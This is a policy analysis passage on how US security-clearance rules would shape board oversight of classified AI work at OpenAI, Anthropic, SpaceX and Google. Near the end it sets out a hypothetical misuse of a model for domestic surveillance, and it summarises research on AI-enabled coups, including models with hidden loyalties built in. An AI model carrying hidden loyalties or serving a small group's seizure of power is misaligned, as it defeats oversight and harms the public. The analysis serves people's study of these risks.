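Companies can run their own checks, but California's law on background investigations makes this harder. An employer that hires an outside investigator must tell the employee what the investigation covers, get written permission and offer a copy of the report. Tom Lyons, who works for a group that counters economic espionage, told a Senate committee that these requirements can prevent checks for foreign influence, because a company should not give a counterintelligence assessment to the person it is about. If the government ran the checks, it could keep the sensitive material and give the company only a recommendation.

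Just Security proposes matching the vetting to what each person could do:

- Most employees would need only a check of their immigration status and of government watch lists.
- People who test unreleased models for dangerous abilities would also answer questions about their foreign contacts.
- The few who could copy a model's weights or switch off its safeguards would face the strictest review, modeled on the rules for clearances.

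The proposal would judge most foreign employees by their contacts and conduct, which seems to fit the risk better than a ban by nationality. A Chinese citizen would still need an individual license for some work, and the policy under the separate rules on military technology is to deny such licenses. The proposal also would not change the rules that keep non-citizens out of classified work.

It recommends that developers record what employees ask their internal models and what the models answer. A company that did so could reconstruct how one of its engineers misused a model in the office, but it would have no comparable record of how a customer used the same model on a hosted classified network.

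### The unpublished testing framework

In June 2026, Trump also issued Executive Order 14409, which set up the first federal process for reviewing the most capable AI models. Companies may submit an unreleased model for a risk assessment up to 30 days before they give it to trusted partners, according to the Federation of American Scientists. The order rules out mandatory licensing. An article in Just Security argues that the administration could not have imposed licensing by executive order alone because it would need statutory authority.

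The government already had a narrower arrangement. The Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* (2026) reports that Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed in May to let the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation examine models before release. OpenAI and Anthropic had made voluntary testing agreements under the previous administration.

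According to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), the administration completed the new framework but had not published it by mid-October. It was unclear which models the framework covered and who was allowed to read it. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, calls the system "voluntary" in name only, because the June export order had shown developers what the government could do to a model it distrusted. Developers can legally decline a review, but they face real pressure to accept.

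Secrecy about the tests could create a new kind of classified information inside AI companies. According to Tech Policy Press, the benchmarking process is to be classified. The publication accepts that some technical details should be, but proposes a public screen so that developers know whether they are covered. If test results are classified too, only a developer's cleared employees could read about a dangerous flaw in an ordinary commercial product. The safety team might have to fix the flaw from a partial description, and the board might have to approve the release without any description of the flaw.

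The developer would still own the model and could run its own tests, and the classification rules would not stop uncleared staff from finding the same flaw on their own. But those staff might not know where to look. A company that takes part in the reviews therefore has a reason to get some safety staff cleared, even if it never sells to the military.

### The cryptography findings

The most recent restriction appears to involve no government order. In early December 2026, The New York Times reported that the National Security Agency had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and limit further work to a small team coordinating with the agency. The two companies had told the government about weaknesses they had found, which they said posed no immediate threat to the public. In a joint statement on December 5, they announced no pause, but said they had restricted access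 to the findings and were adding safeguards to keep their models from helping to develop new attacks.

A company can restrict its own research as it would any trade secret, and can later lift the restriction or make exceptions. Its directors could ask to see the findings under ordinary corporate law, and an exclusion resolution would not justify a refusal.

Government officials normally cannot classify work that a company pays for and does alone, but they might be able to classify the findings of a joint team working under an agreement with the National Security Agency. If they did, the companies would need clearances for the people who had made the discoveries, and any who were not US citizens could lose access to their own work.

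## How the rules would apply to OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceX and Google

DCSA does not announce which of a company's directors it has cleared or which agreements it has required. But OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceX and Google have disclosed a good deal about who elects their boards and who invests in them. The statements below about clearances, exclusions and agreements come from comparing those disclosures with the public rules, not from DCSA's decisions. DCSA would also see side letters, loan contracts and intelligence assessments that could change these conclusions.

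The same questions apply to each company: who controls the board, what rights foreign investors have, who would need a clearance or an exclusion, and which agreement, if any, would fit. For OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX, we assume that the main company holds the facility clearance. Google has a separate subsidiary for government customers, so an alternative could be to clear only part of the corporate group.

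### OpenAI and its foundation

In October 2025, OpenAI reorganized its business as OpenAI Group, a public benefit corporation. This is a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' financial interests. A nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, kept about 26 percent of the shares. Microsoft held about 27 percent, and employees and other investors held the rest. The Foundation controls OpenAI Group regardless of the size of its stake, because it can appoint all of the directors and remove them at any time.

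The regulation defines a parent as the owner of a majority of the voting stock, so the Foundation, with 26 percent of the shares, might not qualify. DCSA would probably treat it as a parent anyway, because the agency considers formal powers and the Foundation can replace the whole board. The Foundation would then need either a clearance at the same level as the company's or an exclusion. Under the procedures manual, it would probably be excluded, because it has no classified work of its own.

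Excluding the OpenAI Foundation from classified information would also exclude OpenAI's main safety body, the Safety and Security Committee, because it is a committee of the Foundation's board. Under commitments OpenAI made to the attorneys general of Delaware and California, the committee can require safeguards for a model or halt its release, even if the model meets the company's own risk thresholds. Its members could still vote to stop a model version built for a classified network, but they couldn't see any classified test results before voting.

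Individual members might know more. When OpenAI reorganized, most of the Foundation's directors also sat on the company's board. One of them, Paul Nakasone, a retired general who had led the National Security Agency, served on the safety committee. If DCSA cleared him as a director of the company, he could read a classified evaluation when he had a need-to-know. He could then tell the committee that he objected to a release, but not give a classified reason.

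The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, was in a weaker position because he sat only on the Foundation's board and attended the company's board meetings as an observer. The commitments, which were made to a state official, entitled him to the information that the company's directors received, but they could not give him access to classified information.

OpenAI would need at least two cleared directors. Sam Altman, as chief executive, would normally be the senior management official, and DCSA would have to clear Bret Taylor as chair. OpenAI could exclude the rest of the board from access to classified information if DCSA agreed.

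OpenAI's best-known foreign investor is SoftBank, a Japanese technology group. In February 2026, SoftBank said that investing a further $30 billion would raise its stake to about 13 percent. MGX, an investment company backed by the government of Abu Dhabi, has joined several of OpenAI's funding rounds. If the Foundation appoints all of OpenAI's directors, neither investor can appoint one unless a private agreement gives it a say. The usual trigger for a security control agreement therefore seems to be missing, and a board resolution might be enough.

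A special board resolution seems more likely, because both investors own shares in OpenAI and are also partners in Stargate, the venture that builds data centers for it. SoftBank has also had leverage through its funding alone. In 2025, it reserved the right to halve a planned $40 billion investment if OpenAI did not reorganize by the end of the year. That condition expired when OpenAI reorganized, but DCSA would look for any similar term in a later deal, because it would let a foreign investor influence decisions about the company's structure.

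Investors can also apply pressure without a contract. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) recounts that OpenAI's board fired Altman on November 17, 2023, and that he returned four days later after an employee revolt and heavy pressure from investors. Most of the directors who had removed him then left. Microsoft, the largest investor at the time, is American, so the episode would not have raised a foreign-ownership question. But a foreign investor that had promised the company its next $30 billion could apply similar pressure, and that influence would not appear in a list of voting rights.

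### Anthropic after its public offering

Anthropic's initial public offering closed on November 20, 2026. The company divides power among several kinds of stock, according to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026):

- Class T belongs to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees with no financial interest in the company, and elects a majority of the directors.
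- Class F is a single share that belongs to a company owned by the seven co-founders. It carries 50.1 percent of the vote on general matters.
- Class A is the ordinary stock that the public can buy, with one vote per share.
- Class N belongs mainly to business partners. It has the same claim on profits as Class A but generally no vote.
- Class E belongs to employees other than the founders, who can vote only on a few matters.

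The offering changed who fills three of the seven board seats. The table shows the arrangement before the offering, as described in *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), and the final terms, which *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) took from the prospectus.

| Seats | Who elected them before | Who elects them now |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | The trust | The trust, with an extra approval step for one seat |
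| 2 | Common shareholders | The general vote, in which the founders have a majority |
| 1 | Investors with voting preferred stock | The general vote, in which the founders have a majority |

This probably simplified Anthropic's position on foreign influence. Before the offering, outside investors had their own board seat to fill, and DCSA would have had to ask how many of the votes for it foreign investors held. Now the founders can outvote all other shareholders combined.

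The trust's majority is not guaranteed, because one of its four seats is subject to the extra approval step. According to Ifeng (2026), which relayed a TechCrunch report, a board committee can refuse to approve the trust's choice for that seat, or its removal of that director without cause, and put the question to an employee vote. The trust can therefore count on three seats, the founders can count on three, and the employees may decide the seventh. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, but that the trust will run Anthropic once enough founders have left. A cleared company would have to report such a shift in control to DCSA when it happened.

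Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and his sister Daniela Amodei, its president and board chair, would both need clearances under the rules. Both are founders, and the trust elected neither of them. Anthropic could therefore meet the minimum by clearing only these two directors, which would keep every director the trust elected out of its classified work.

The trust's directors might be able to change this without asking for special treatment. If the bylaws let a majority of the board choose its chair, they could elect one of themselves, and DCSA would have to process that person for a clearance. Rotating the chair among them would lead to clearances for all who were eligible.

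Vas Narasimhan, one of Anthropic's trust-elected directors, is also chief executive of the Swiss drug company Novartis. Anthropic would therefore have to answer "yes" to question 8 of Standard Form 328, and Narasimhan would have to describe his foreign job. The job would not bar him from the board, but it would make excluding him from access to classified information a more natural choice than excluding a director without a foreign employer.

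Zinner puts Amazon's stake at 14.6 percent and Google's at 13.4 percent, all in Class N. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that an earlier filing capped Amazon's stake at 12 percent, and it is unclear how the two figures fit together. The difference hardly matters for foreign influence because both companies are American.

Their ability to sell their shares matters more, because Class N shares generally become voting Class A shares when sold to an unaffiliated buyer. If Amazon sold its whole stake to a Gulf sovereign fund, the fund would get a little over 8 percent of the general vote. The fund still could not elect a director against the founders' wishes, but Anthropic would have a large new foreign shareholder to report.

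**Foreign investors.** Several sovereign investors own part of Anthropic. Singapore's GIC and Abu Dhabi's MGX helped lead a $30 billion funding round in February 2026, which valued the company at $380 billion, and the Qatar Investment Authority has also invested. Buying 5 percent of the company in that round would have taken $19 billion, so probably none of them reached 5 percent through that round alone.

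But the threshold on the form is 5 percent of any class of stock. Amazon's and Google's Class N shares make up 28 percent of Anthropic, so Class A can be at most 72 percent. An investor with 3.6 percent of Anthropic could therefore own 5 percent of Class A. Nonvoting stock held by Americans lets a foreign investor in the voting stock reach the disclosure threshold with a smaller share of the company.

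That investor would normally have only about 2.5 percent of the general vote. But if a majority of the continuing founders cannot agree, the founders' votes generally follow those of the Class A shareholders, according to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026). 5 percent of Class A would then in effect count for 5 percent of the whole vote.

One of the newest owners is TSMC Partners, an arm of the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC and one of seven buyers in a $26 billion private sale alongside the offering. Zinner's figures for Google, AMD and Broadcom add up to about $13.5 billion, which leaves $12.5 billion for TSMC Partners, NVIDIA, Micron and Microsoft together. At the $965 billion valuation that Anthropic (2026) announced in May, Amazon's and Google's Class N shares would be worth $270 billion. Even if TSMC Partners had paid the whole $12.5 billion, it would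 have bought less than 5 percent of the Class N shares.

The employees' Class E shares could cause more paperwork than TSMC's shares. Class E has no economic value, but it is a class of stock, and many AI researchers are not US citizens. If employees from one foreign country together held 5 percent of Class E, the form, read literally, would require Anthropic to identify each of them. DCSA might well decide that this was pointless, but it could not ignore the shares entirely, because the employees may decide who gets the seventh board seat.

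None of these investors is known to have a right to appoint a director. Based on public information, a board resolution would suit Anthropic best, or a special board resolution if DCSA were concerned about foreign suppliers.

### Whether trustees count as key management personnel

The rules on key management personnel cover majority owners and officials with influence over the company. They do not appear to mention trustees who elect the company's directors but do not work there.

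The main reason to include the trustees is their power over the board. They choose up to four of Anthropic's seven directors, and the foreign-influence test counts even the ability to influence one appointment as power. Anthropic's charter also gave them advance notice of certain board actions that could materially affect the business, according to Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023). Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, describes the trust as able to stop company decisions. It would presumably do this through the directors it elects, as loops suggests.

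The main reason not to require clearances for Anthropic's trustees is that they don't manage the company. Popular AI points out that Anthropic's prospectus explicitly denies them authority over strategy and daily management. They occasionally elect directors, but that is different from running a cleared facility, which would require a clearance.

DCSA would probably count the trustees, or the trust as a body, among those with influence over the company, and accept their exclusion from classified information. Clearing them would be hard to justify, since they have no task on any classified contract. Anthropic said when Richard Fontaine became a trustee that he had worked at the National Security Council and spent four years on the Defense Policy Board. That experience may help him ask good questions, but it does not entitle him to read classified material now.

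If Anthropic used the standard certificate for individuals to exclude its trustees, its board would have to state that each trustee was not in a position to harm classified contracts. It would be hard to say this, because the trustees could replace directors who had accepted a military contract with directors who opposed it. The kind of resolution used for parent companies would fit better, because the trust would keep its power over appointments and would only have to stay out of decisions about protecting classified information.

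Advance notice could also become a problem. Loops includes the transfer of a sufficiently capable model in its list of actions. Suppose Anthropic planned to deliver such a model to an agency whose identity was classified, and the charter treated this as a transfer. The company could tell the trustees that a government customer would receive the model, but not which customer or for what purpose. The trustees would know that a transfer they were supposed to watch for was about to happen, but would have little basis for judging it.

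A trustee who was not a US citizen would count as a foreign interest. Existing trustees choose new ones by majority vote, according to Zinner, and one of the five positions was vacant when Anthropic filed the prospectus. A single non-citizen among four trustees could block a decision by creating a tie. Anthropic would have to disclose this, along with the trustees' names. Companies also list a trust's beneficiaries on the form. This trust serves a purpose and not a group of people, so Anthropic would have to explain why it listed none.

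The same reasoning applies more strongly to the OpenAI Foundation, which appoints every director. A company cannot avoid the question by giving control to a nonprofit or a trust, because the rules depend on who has power, not who receives the profits.

### SpaceX and its controlling founder

SpaceX completed its purchase of the AI developer xAI in February 2026. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) estimated that Elon Musk would hold about 82.4 percent of the votes after the company's June offering. Most of those votes come from Class B shares, which have ten votes each and elect a majority of the board by themselves. Musk can also determine who fills the remaining seats, and he is chair, chief executive and chief technical officer.

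SpaceX shareholders other than Musk together have 17.6 percent of the votes. If foreign investors held half of those, they would have 8.8 percent and could not elect any directors. Musk is a US citizen, so no foreign shareholder could direct the company by voting.

SpaceX has foreign shareholders. Humain, an AI company owned by Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund, invested $3 billion in xAI shortly before the merger and received SpaceX shares in exchange. At the merger's $1.25 trillion valuation, that was about 0.24 percent of the combined company. MGX and the Qatar Investment Authority had also invested in xAI. ProPublica reported in 2025, citing court testimony, that SpaceX had investors from China, some of them listed directly as shareholders. The sizes of those stakes are not public, and DCSA would consider the investors' identities and any access to information even if they had little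 or no voting power.

Musk's control also concentrates the risk in one person. A foreign government that wanted to influence SpaceX would gain little by approaching the other shareholders, but it might pressure Musk's other businesses, such as Tesla, which has a large factory in Shanghai. DCSA could consider this under the last and broadest of its eight factors. A board resolution would not address it, because such resolutions deal with foreign shareholders.

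Musk would need a clearance as SpaceX's chair, as its chief executive and as someone who actually manages it. SpaceX could in principle exclude every other director from access to classified information. The Wall Street Journal reported in December 2024 that Musk held a Top Secret clearance but did not have access to some of SpaceX's most secret programs. A controlling owner can therefore know less about part of the business than the employees who work on it.

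This control weakens independent oversight. A director who objected to a classified project would depend on Musk for reelection. SpaceX is a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules, so it does not need a majority of independent directors on its board. Anthropic has the same status, but its founders can normally elect only three of its seven directors.

A foreign-controlled company would have more independent supervision of its classified work than an American-controlled one, because a special security agreement would require cleared outside directors and a permanent security committee. An American-controlled company can do the same work with one cleared director, who may also be its controlling shareholder. The rules, which protect secrets from foreign owners, largely let American owners decide who supervises them.

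SpaceX's clearance could cover xAI's work only if SpaceX had absorbed xAI completely. If xAI remains a separate legal entity, it needs its own.

### Google and its public-sector subsidiary

Millions of people own shares in Google's parent, Alphabet, directly or through funds. But its founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, have slightly more than half of the votes between them because their Class B shares have ten votes each. Both are US citizens, and no foreign investor is known to have a right to appoint a director. Foreign ownership alone would probably require at most a board resolution, and perhaps no action at all.

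In 2022, Google set up Google Public Sector, a subsidiary that sells to federal, state and local governments and to schools. If this subsidiary holds the facility clearance, Google could exclude the subsidiary's parent companies, up to and including Alphabet, from access to its classified work. None of Alphabet's directors, including its chief executive and founders, would then need a clearance unless DCSA found that one of them was actually running the cleared business.

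Google's research is a harder problem because Google DeepMind, which develops the Gemini models, has its headquarters and many employees in London. A business organized under British law counts as a foreign interest even if an American company owns all of it. If Google Public Sector relied on such a business for models or technical support, it would have to disclose the arrangement. DCSA would probably worry much less about this arrangement than about a foreign owner, because Americans ultimately control the business and Britain is a close ally. A special board resolution and a technology control plan could cover the supply of models and contacts between the two staffs.

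British researchers cannot get ordinary American clearances. If a Gemini model failed on a classified network, the London researchers who trained it could learn no more about the failure than an outside developer whose model runs on another company's servers. Google could assign cleared American engineers to investigate, but they might not be the ones who know the model best.

Google DeepMind also has internal councils that review the safety of its models. Their members can assess the ordinary version of a model before Google Public Sector receives it, but they could not read classified evidence about a version that an agency had modified.

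### Clearing the whole company or only a subsidiary

Any of the four companies could, in principle, either set up a government subsidiary or ask for a clearance that covered its main operating company. DCSA would consider foreign investors in both cases, because it traces ownership through every parent company. The choice mainly affects who can know about the work and who can still refuse it.

| | Main company cleared | Subsidiary cleared, parent excluded |
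|---|---|---|
| Main board | The chief executive and the chair normally have clearances | No director needs a clearance because of that seat |
| Safety researchers | The company can have them cleared if a contract requires it | They would have to work for the subsidiary as employees or consultants |
| Foreign influence | DCSA examines all of the company's ties | DCSA examines the subsidiary's ties and its owners |
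| Model supply | The developer and the contractor are the same company | The subsidiary depends on its parent for new models |
| Ordinary business | Security obligations reach the head office | Most of the group can operate as before |

How much a safety body can examine depends on the stage at which it has to approve a release. Before a general model goes to any customer, the body can examine it fully under either structure, because nothing about the model is classified. It can also set conditions for later use. If an agency or a contractor then trains the model on classified documents, they may produce a new version that the body has never tested. Once the model is in use on the classified network, incidents and misuse there may be visible only to people with clearances.

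Suppose a company's safety committee must approve every release by majority vote. Its five members are the board's chair, an employee who works on classified evaluations, and three outside experts without clearances. An agency asks for a version of the model trained on Secret reports. If the main company holds the facility clearance, the chair and the employee can read the test results, so approval requires at least one vote from a member who cannot. If only a subsidiary holds the facility clearance, none of the five can read the results unless they also have a cleared job there.

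Clearing the main company therefore gives a safety body a better chance of being informed, but it also makes the legal basis for blocking a release less certain. If three excluded directors use their majority to stop a release that an agency has paid for, the agency could argue that the board was wrong to certify that none of them could harm the agency's contract.

Excluding a parent company does not require that statement, and the parent gives up authority only over the protection of classified information. Under the subsidiary structure, the parent's safety committee would have less information but a clearer right to refuse, because it could decline to supply a dangerous model, or attach conditions to its use, without contradicting the exclusion resolution.

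That right works best before delivery. A parent could license its model to the subsidiary on the condition that nobody trains a new version of it or uses it for certain purposes without approval from a named safety reviewer in the subsidiary. The reviewer would have a clearance and access to the classified evidence, and would tell the parent only whether any concerns remained unresolved. The agency would have to accept these terms in advance. The arrangement would be of little use if the reviewer reported to the subsidiary's sales director, so the parent should also reserve the right to approve the reviewer's dismissal.

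A main company with its own clearance could form a cleared panel within its safety committee. This would be harder for OpenAI because its committee belongs to the Foundation, which sits above the operating company, OpenAI Group, and would not be covered by the Group's clearance. The Foundation could seek its own clearance if a contract required its committee to see classified information, or it could authorize committee members who also serve OpenAI Group to decide on classified releases. The second option is probably easier to arrange, but it would leave the decision to people who share responsibility for the company's business.

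Anthropic's trustees do not approve individual releases, so moving the classified work to a subsidiary would affect them less directly. The trust's directors, however, would become directors of an excluded parent, where even the chair would no longer need a clearance, and the move would remove the simplest way for one of them to gain access. On paper, SpaceX could use a subsidiary to keep Musk out of some work, but DCSA would have to be satisfied that he was not actually running the subsidiary, despite holding 82 percent of the parent's votes.

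### The four companies compared

The conclusions in this table apply the public rules to public facts. None of them reports a decision by DCSA.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | SpaceX | Google |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who controls the board | The OpenAI Foundation appoints every director | The trust elects four directors, one subject to extra approval; the founders can elect three | Musk | Page and Brin have slightly over half of Alphabet's votes |
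| Notable foreign investors | SoftBank, about 13%; MGX | GIC, MGX, the Qatar Investment Authority and TSMC Partners | Humain, MGX, the Qatar Investment Authority and reported Chinese investors | None known to have special rights |
| Known foreign right to a board seat | None | None | None | None |
| Structure assumed | Main company cleared | Main company cleared | Main company cleared | Public-sector subsidiary cleared |
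| Fewest main-board directors with clearances | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Likely exclusions | The Foundation and most directors | The trustees and most directors, including all those the trust elected | Every director except Musk | Alphabet and the other parent companies |
| Agreement that would probably fit | Special board resolution | Board resolution, possibly a special one | Board resolution, if any | Special board resolution for ties to London, if any |
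| Main effect on safety oversight | The committee that can halt releases could not see classified evidence | The directors chosen to protect the mission could all lack access | No independent director would need access | Safety reviewers in London could assess only the unclassified model |

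## Whether restricted access makes misuse easier, and what would reduce the risk

If the rules apply as described above, none of the four companies would need more than two cleared directors on its main board. This protects secrets, but it also leaves very few people who could notice if someone misused the company's AI on a classified network.

### How a small group could misuse a classified model

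Take the nine-director AI company, with the chief executive as its only cleared director. Suppose an official wants a version of its model that searches Americans' private messages for people who might organize protests. The project could go ahead as follows:

1. The official and the chief executive agree on the work, and the agency classifies it.
2. A few cleared engineers adapt the model. They see a technical request but may not learn its purpose, because need-to-know applies to them too.
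3. The model does searches that would once have taken hundreds of analysts.
4. The other eight directors see that revenue from a contract has grown, but not why.
5. A suspicious director cannot read the files. A suspicious engineer can read some of them, but has no vote on the board and could commit a crime by telling the director.

Little of this would look unusual apart from the project's purpose. Companies also exclude directors, and agencies also limit who has a need to know, on lawful contracts. Classifying the project to hide lawbreaking would violate Obama's order, but someone with access would have to recognize the violation and challenge it.

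Something similar has happened without advanced AI. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, President George W. Bush secretly authorized the National Security Agency to intercept some Americans' international communications without court orders, and telephone companies helped. In a 2009 report, the inspectors general of five agencies described how a single Justice Department lawyer, John Yoo, made the initial legal assessment. Narrow access helped the legally doubtful program survive for years. A few lawyers who gained access later found serious flaws in Yoo's assessment, and their review led Bush to change the program in 2004, after senior officials prepared to resign. The public learned of the program from The New York Times in December 2005.

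### What the warnings about AI and power assume

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, argue that AI could make it easier to seize power. Anyone attempting a coup has needed soldiers, officials and experts, who could refuse to help. If AI can do their jobs, a leader needs fewer willing people. The paper identifies three dangers: AI systems loyal to one leader, hidden loyalties built into a model, and a small group's exclusive access to the most powerful systems.

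The clearance rules bear most directly on exclusive access. They could also make hidden loyalties harder to find, because fewer researchers can examine a model that an agency has modified with classified data.

The paper's worst scenarios depend on AI that matches or exceeds leading human experts in fields such as strategy, cyberattack and weapons development, and on leaders being able to use it before other institutions react. The surveillance project above requires only a model that can read and sort messages, so smaller abuses are the more immediate concern.

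The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* predicts that Washington will take control of AI companies gradually, through reporting duties, conditions on releases and then classified development, with outright seizure only as a last resort. This forecast assumes that the military will come to depend on the companies' models and will not accept a supplier's veto. If the forecast is right, a company will find it harder to refuse an official who intends to break the law, though the forecast does not assume that officials intend to do so.

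*Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a paper from the British defense think tank RUSI, focuses more on how governments make these decisions. It argues that treating access to AI as a security matter leaves the choice to "a narrow few," on terms outsiders cannot see. It accepts that some restrictions are reasonable, but calls for published criteria and a way to contest them.

None of these works shows that a facility clearance has led to the misuse of AI, and there appears to be no public case of it. The argument rests on how the rules work and on older secret programs.

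### The case for keeping access narrow

Foreign intelligence services have strong reasons to target AI companies, and each additional person with access is one more they can recruit, deceive or hack. *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security* (Arnold, 2025) cites a former FBI director's statement that the bureau was opening a new China-related counterintelligence investigation every 12 hours. It also relies on a report by the consultancy Gladstone AI, which found that attacks costing less than $20,000 could paralyze a data center. This evidence mostly concerns commercial research and equipment, not directors who leak classified files, but a director's notes or laptop could be an easy target.

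More than two people may know about classified work even when access is narrow. In the example, 63 people have clearances, and any of the 60 engineers and analysts might object. Federal law lets contractors' employees take classified concerns to an inspector general or the congressional intelligence committees. A conspiracy involving dozens of people would be hard to keep secret, but AI weakens this protection if it means a project needs fewer people.

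Giving directors more power also raises a democratic objection, because voters elect the President and Congress but not an AI company's board. A director with access could obstruct a lawful military operation for commercial or personal reasons. The appeals court majority that upheld the Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic took seriously the danger of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during important operations, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

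These are good reasons not to brief every director on every program, but weaker ones for leaving a company with no informed director who is independent of management. Adding three cleared independent directors to 63 cleared people increases the number who could leak by less than 5 percent, and it gives the company three independent directors who could object where it had none.

American-controlled companies are not required to have outside directors with security clearances. Defenders of the present system can point to such directors at companies with foreign-ownership agreements, but GAO's 1996 review found that most of them did little.

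### What the inspections look for

Government inspections are a better safeguard against lost secrets than against unlawful use. The notice that made the NISPOM a regulation (Federal Register, 2020) gives its purpose as preventing "unauthorized disclosure" of classified information. It also introduced a requirement that all cleared contractor staff report matters such as foreign travel and contacts. The regulation does not appear to contain a similar duty to report a customer's illegal use of a product.

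DCSA therefore has reason to ask who entered a room, whether they had clearances and where the documents went. A company could run an illegal surveillance program and still get a good rating if it secured its rooms and documents well. The inspection is not designed to find such a program, though an inspector who happened to notice it might report it.

Officials outside DCSA look for unlawful use. Agency lawyers review operations, inspectors general investigate complaints, and congressional committees can demand briefings. A special court also supervises some kinds of surveillance. These checks are more serious than anything DCSA does, and ignoring them would exaggerate the risk.

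However, Congress can question only the programs it knows about, and the President can dismiss most inspectors general. These bodies also examine the government more than its suppliers. An inspector general who found that an agency had misused a model might not tell the supplier's board, which could go on approving new versions.

### Depending on the agency that grants clearances

A director with a security clearance can read classified work that other directors cannot, but only as long as the government continues to approve that access. If the Pentagon is also the customer, the official who wants a controversial project and the agency that manages the director's clearance both answer to the Secretary of Defense.

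The leading case on challenging clearance decisions is Department of the Navy v. Egan (1988, opinion on FindLaw). Thomas Egan was a laborer at a Washington State facility that repaired nuclear-armed Trident submarines. The Navy denied him a clearance because he had convictions for assault and illegal gun possession and had not disclosed two earlier gun convictions. He answered that he had served his sentences and had misunderstood the form. Every job at the facility was sensitive, so the Navy dismissed him.

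Egan appealed to the Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears federal employees' challenges to dismissals. The Supreme Court ruled 5–3 that the board could check whether his job required a clearance, whether the Navy had denied him one and whether it could have transferred him, but not whether the denial was justified.

The majority reasoned that no one has a right to a clearance, and that granting one means predicting how a person will behave. The government may grant a clearance only when doing so is clearly consistent with national security, so doubts count against the applicant. The board normally asks which side has the better evidence, and that test would have reversed the presumption against the applicant. Courts usually presume that people can appeal government decisions, but that presumption "runs aground" on national security concerns, according to the passage quoted in Fed Circuit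 Blog's *Department of the Navy v. Egan*.

*Egan* was about what Congress had authorized one board to do. Fisher (2009), in *Judicial Interpretations of Egan*, a study for the Law Library of Congress, notes that officials and scholars have since cited the case to support much wider presidential power, even unchecked power over access to secrets. The opinion itself allows Congress to provide for more review.

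Courts still disagree about how far Egan reaches when someone alleges retaliation:

- In April 2026, the federal appeals court in Chicago rejected a suit by a former Homeland Security employee. He said his clearance had stalled because he had complained of disability discrimination. The court relied on Egan, according to Bloomberg Law's *Former DHS Worker’s Appeal of Security Clearance Review Denied* (2026).
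- In Washington, Judge Amir Ali stopped the government from summarily revoking the clearance of Mark Zaid, a lawyer who had represented whistleblowers. Several other judges there had blocked similar penalties against lawyers, as PBS's *Judge blocks Trump effort to strip security clearance from attorney* reports. The government could still revoke Zaid's clearance for independent reasons.
- In May 2026, a government lawyer told the appeals court in Washington that judges could not review a presidential order denying clearances even if it targeted all Catholics or all Jews. Curriden (2026), in *DOJ, Four Law Firms Clash at D.C. Court of Appeals*, describes the hearing, and no ruling appears to have followed by early December.

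A director who lost a clearance after objecting to a project would have an uncertain retaliation case. Retaliation would be easiest to prove if an official had put the motive in writing. If the official had cited a foreign business contact instead, a judge might refuse to consider whether that was the real reason.

Contractors' personnel can normally get a hearing under Eisenhower's 1960 order, but it can take months, and by then the project may be over.

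The company also depends on the government, because the responsible agency judges whether the company poses an unacceptable security risk, under the regulation in the eCFR. A chief executive who wants more contracts has a reason to choose cleared directors who get along with the government, even if officials never threaten anyone.

### Which remedies the rules allow

Companies could adopt most of the possible remedies without a change in the law, but several depend on information that the government controls access to.

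| Remedy | Do present rules allow it? | Government consent needed |
|---|---|---|
| Clear a majority of independent directors | Yes, if DCSA identifies them as needing clearances | A clearance for each director, and access to the particular work |
| Create a cleared safety committee | Yes | The same |
| Clear a trustee or foundation director | Yes, usually by a separate grant of access | The agency responsible for the information |
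| Give the full board unclassified summaries | Yes | None, unless it is unclear whether a fact is classified |
| Keep usage limits in the contract | Yes | The customer's agreement |
| Refuse new work | Yes, unless another law compels the company to accept | None |
| Leave an existing contract | Only on the terms of the contract | The customer's agreement to an exit clause |

### Clearing independent directors

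In the nine-director company, six of the eight directors other than the chief executive are US citizens. If all eight are independent of management, five cleared directors would be a majority of the independent directors. The company could write bylaws that rotate the chair among those five, and DCSA would then have to process each of them for a clearance. The number of cleared people would rise from 63 to 68.

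The main drawback of requiring clearances is delay, about six months for a Secret clearance. The process also favors people with few foreign ties, so it could keep some of the best AI researchers from seeing the work.

The contract should also make oversight by independent directors part of the company's work, because without a need-to-know none of the five could read about the surveillance project. An agency might refuse this for its most sensitive programs, but the company would then know before signing that no independent director could supervise the work.

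A safety committee of three cleared independent directors would cost less and expose fewer people to secrets. It could be set up like the committees at large defense contractors, but it would also need the authority to stop a model from being released or used in a particular way, and a cleared technical expert who doesn't report to the project's manager.

The main weakness of a three-person committee is that its members can become too close to the customer or to one another. They also couldn't explain a classified objection to the other directors. The board could agree in advance that one member's objection pauses the work until the full committee has reviewed it. This would protect a lone dissenter, but it could delay urgent military work, so the agency would probably demand exceptions.

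### A cleared trustee or foundation director

OpenAI's Foundation and Anthropic's trust are separate from the companies they help to control, so clearing a company's own directors does not give either body access to classified work. But according to the eCFR, the regulation does not limit agencies' authority to grant access, outside the contractor program, to "any individual designated by them." An agency could therefore brief one of Anthropic's trustees, or Zico Kolter as chair of OpenAI's safety committee, without clearing the whole body.

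That person could use classified knowledge when voting on directors or a release. Anthropic's trustees, unlike its employees, could replace a director who had ignored an abuse.

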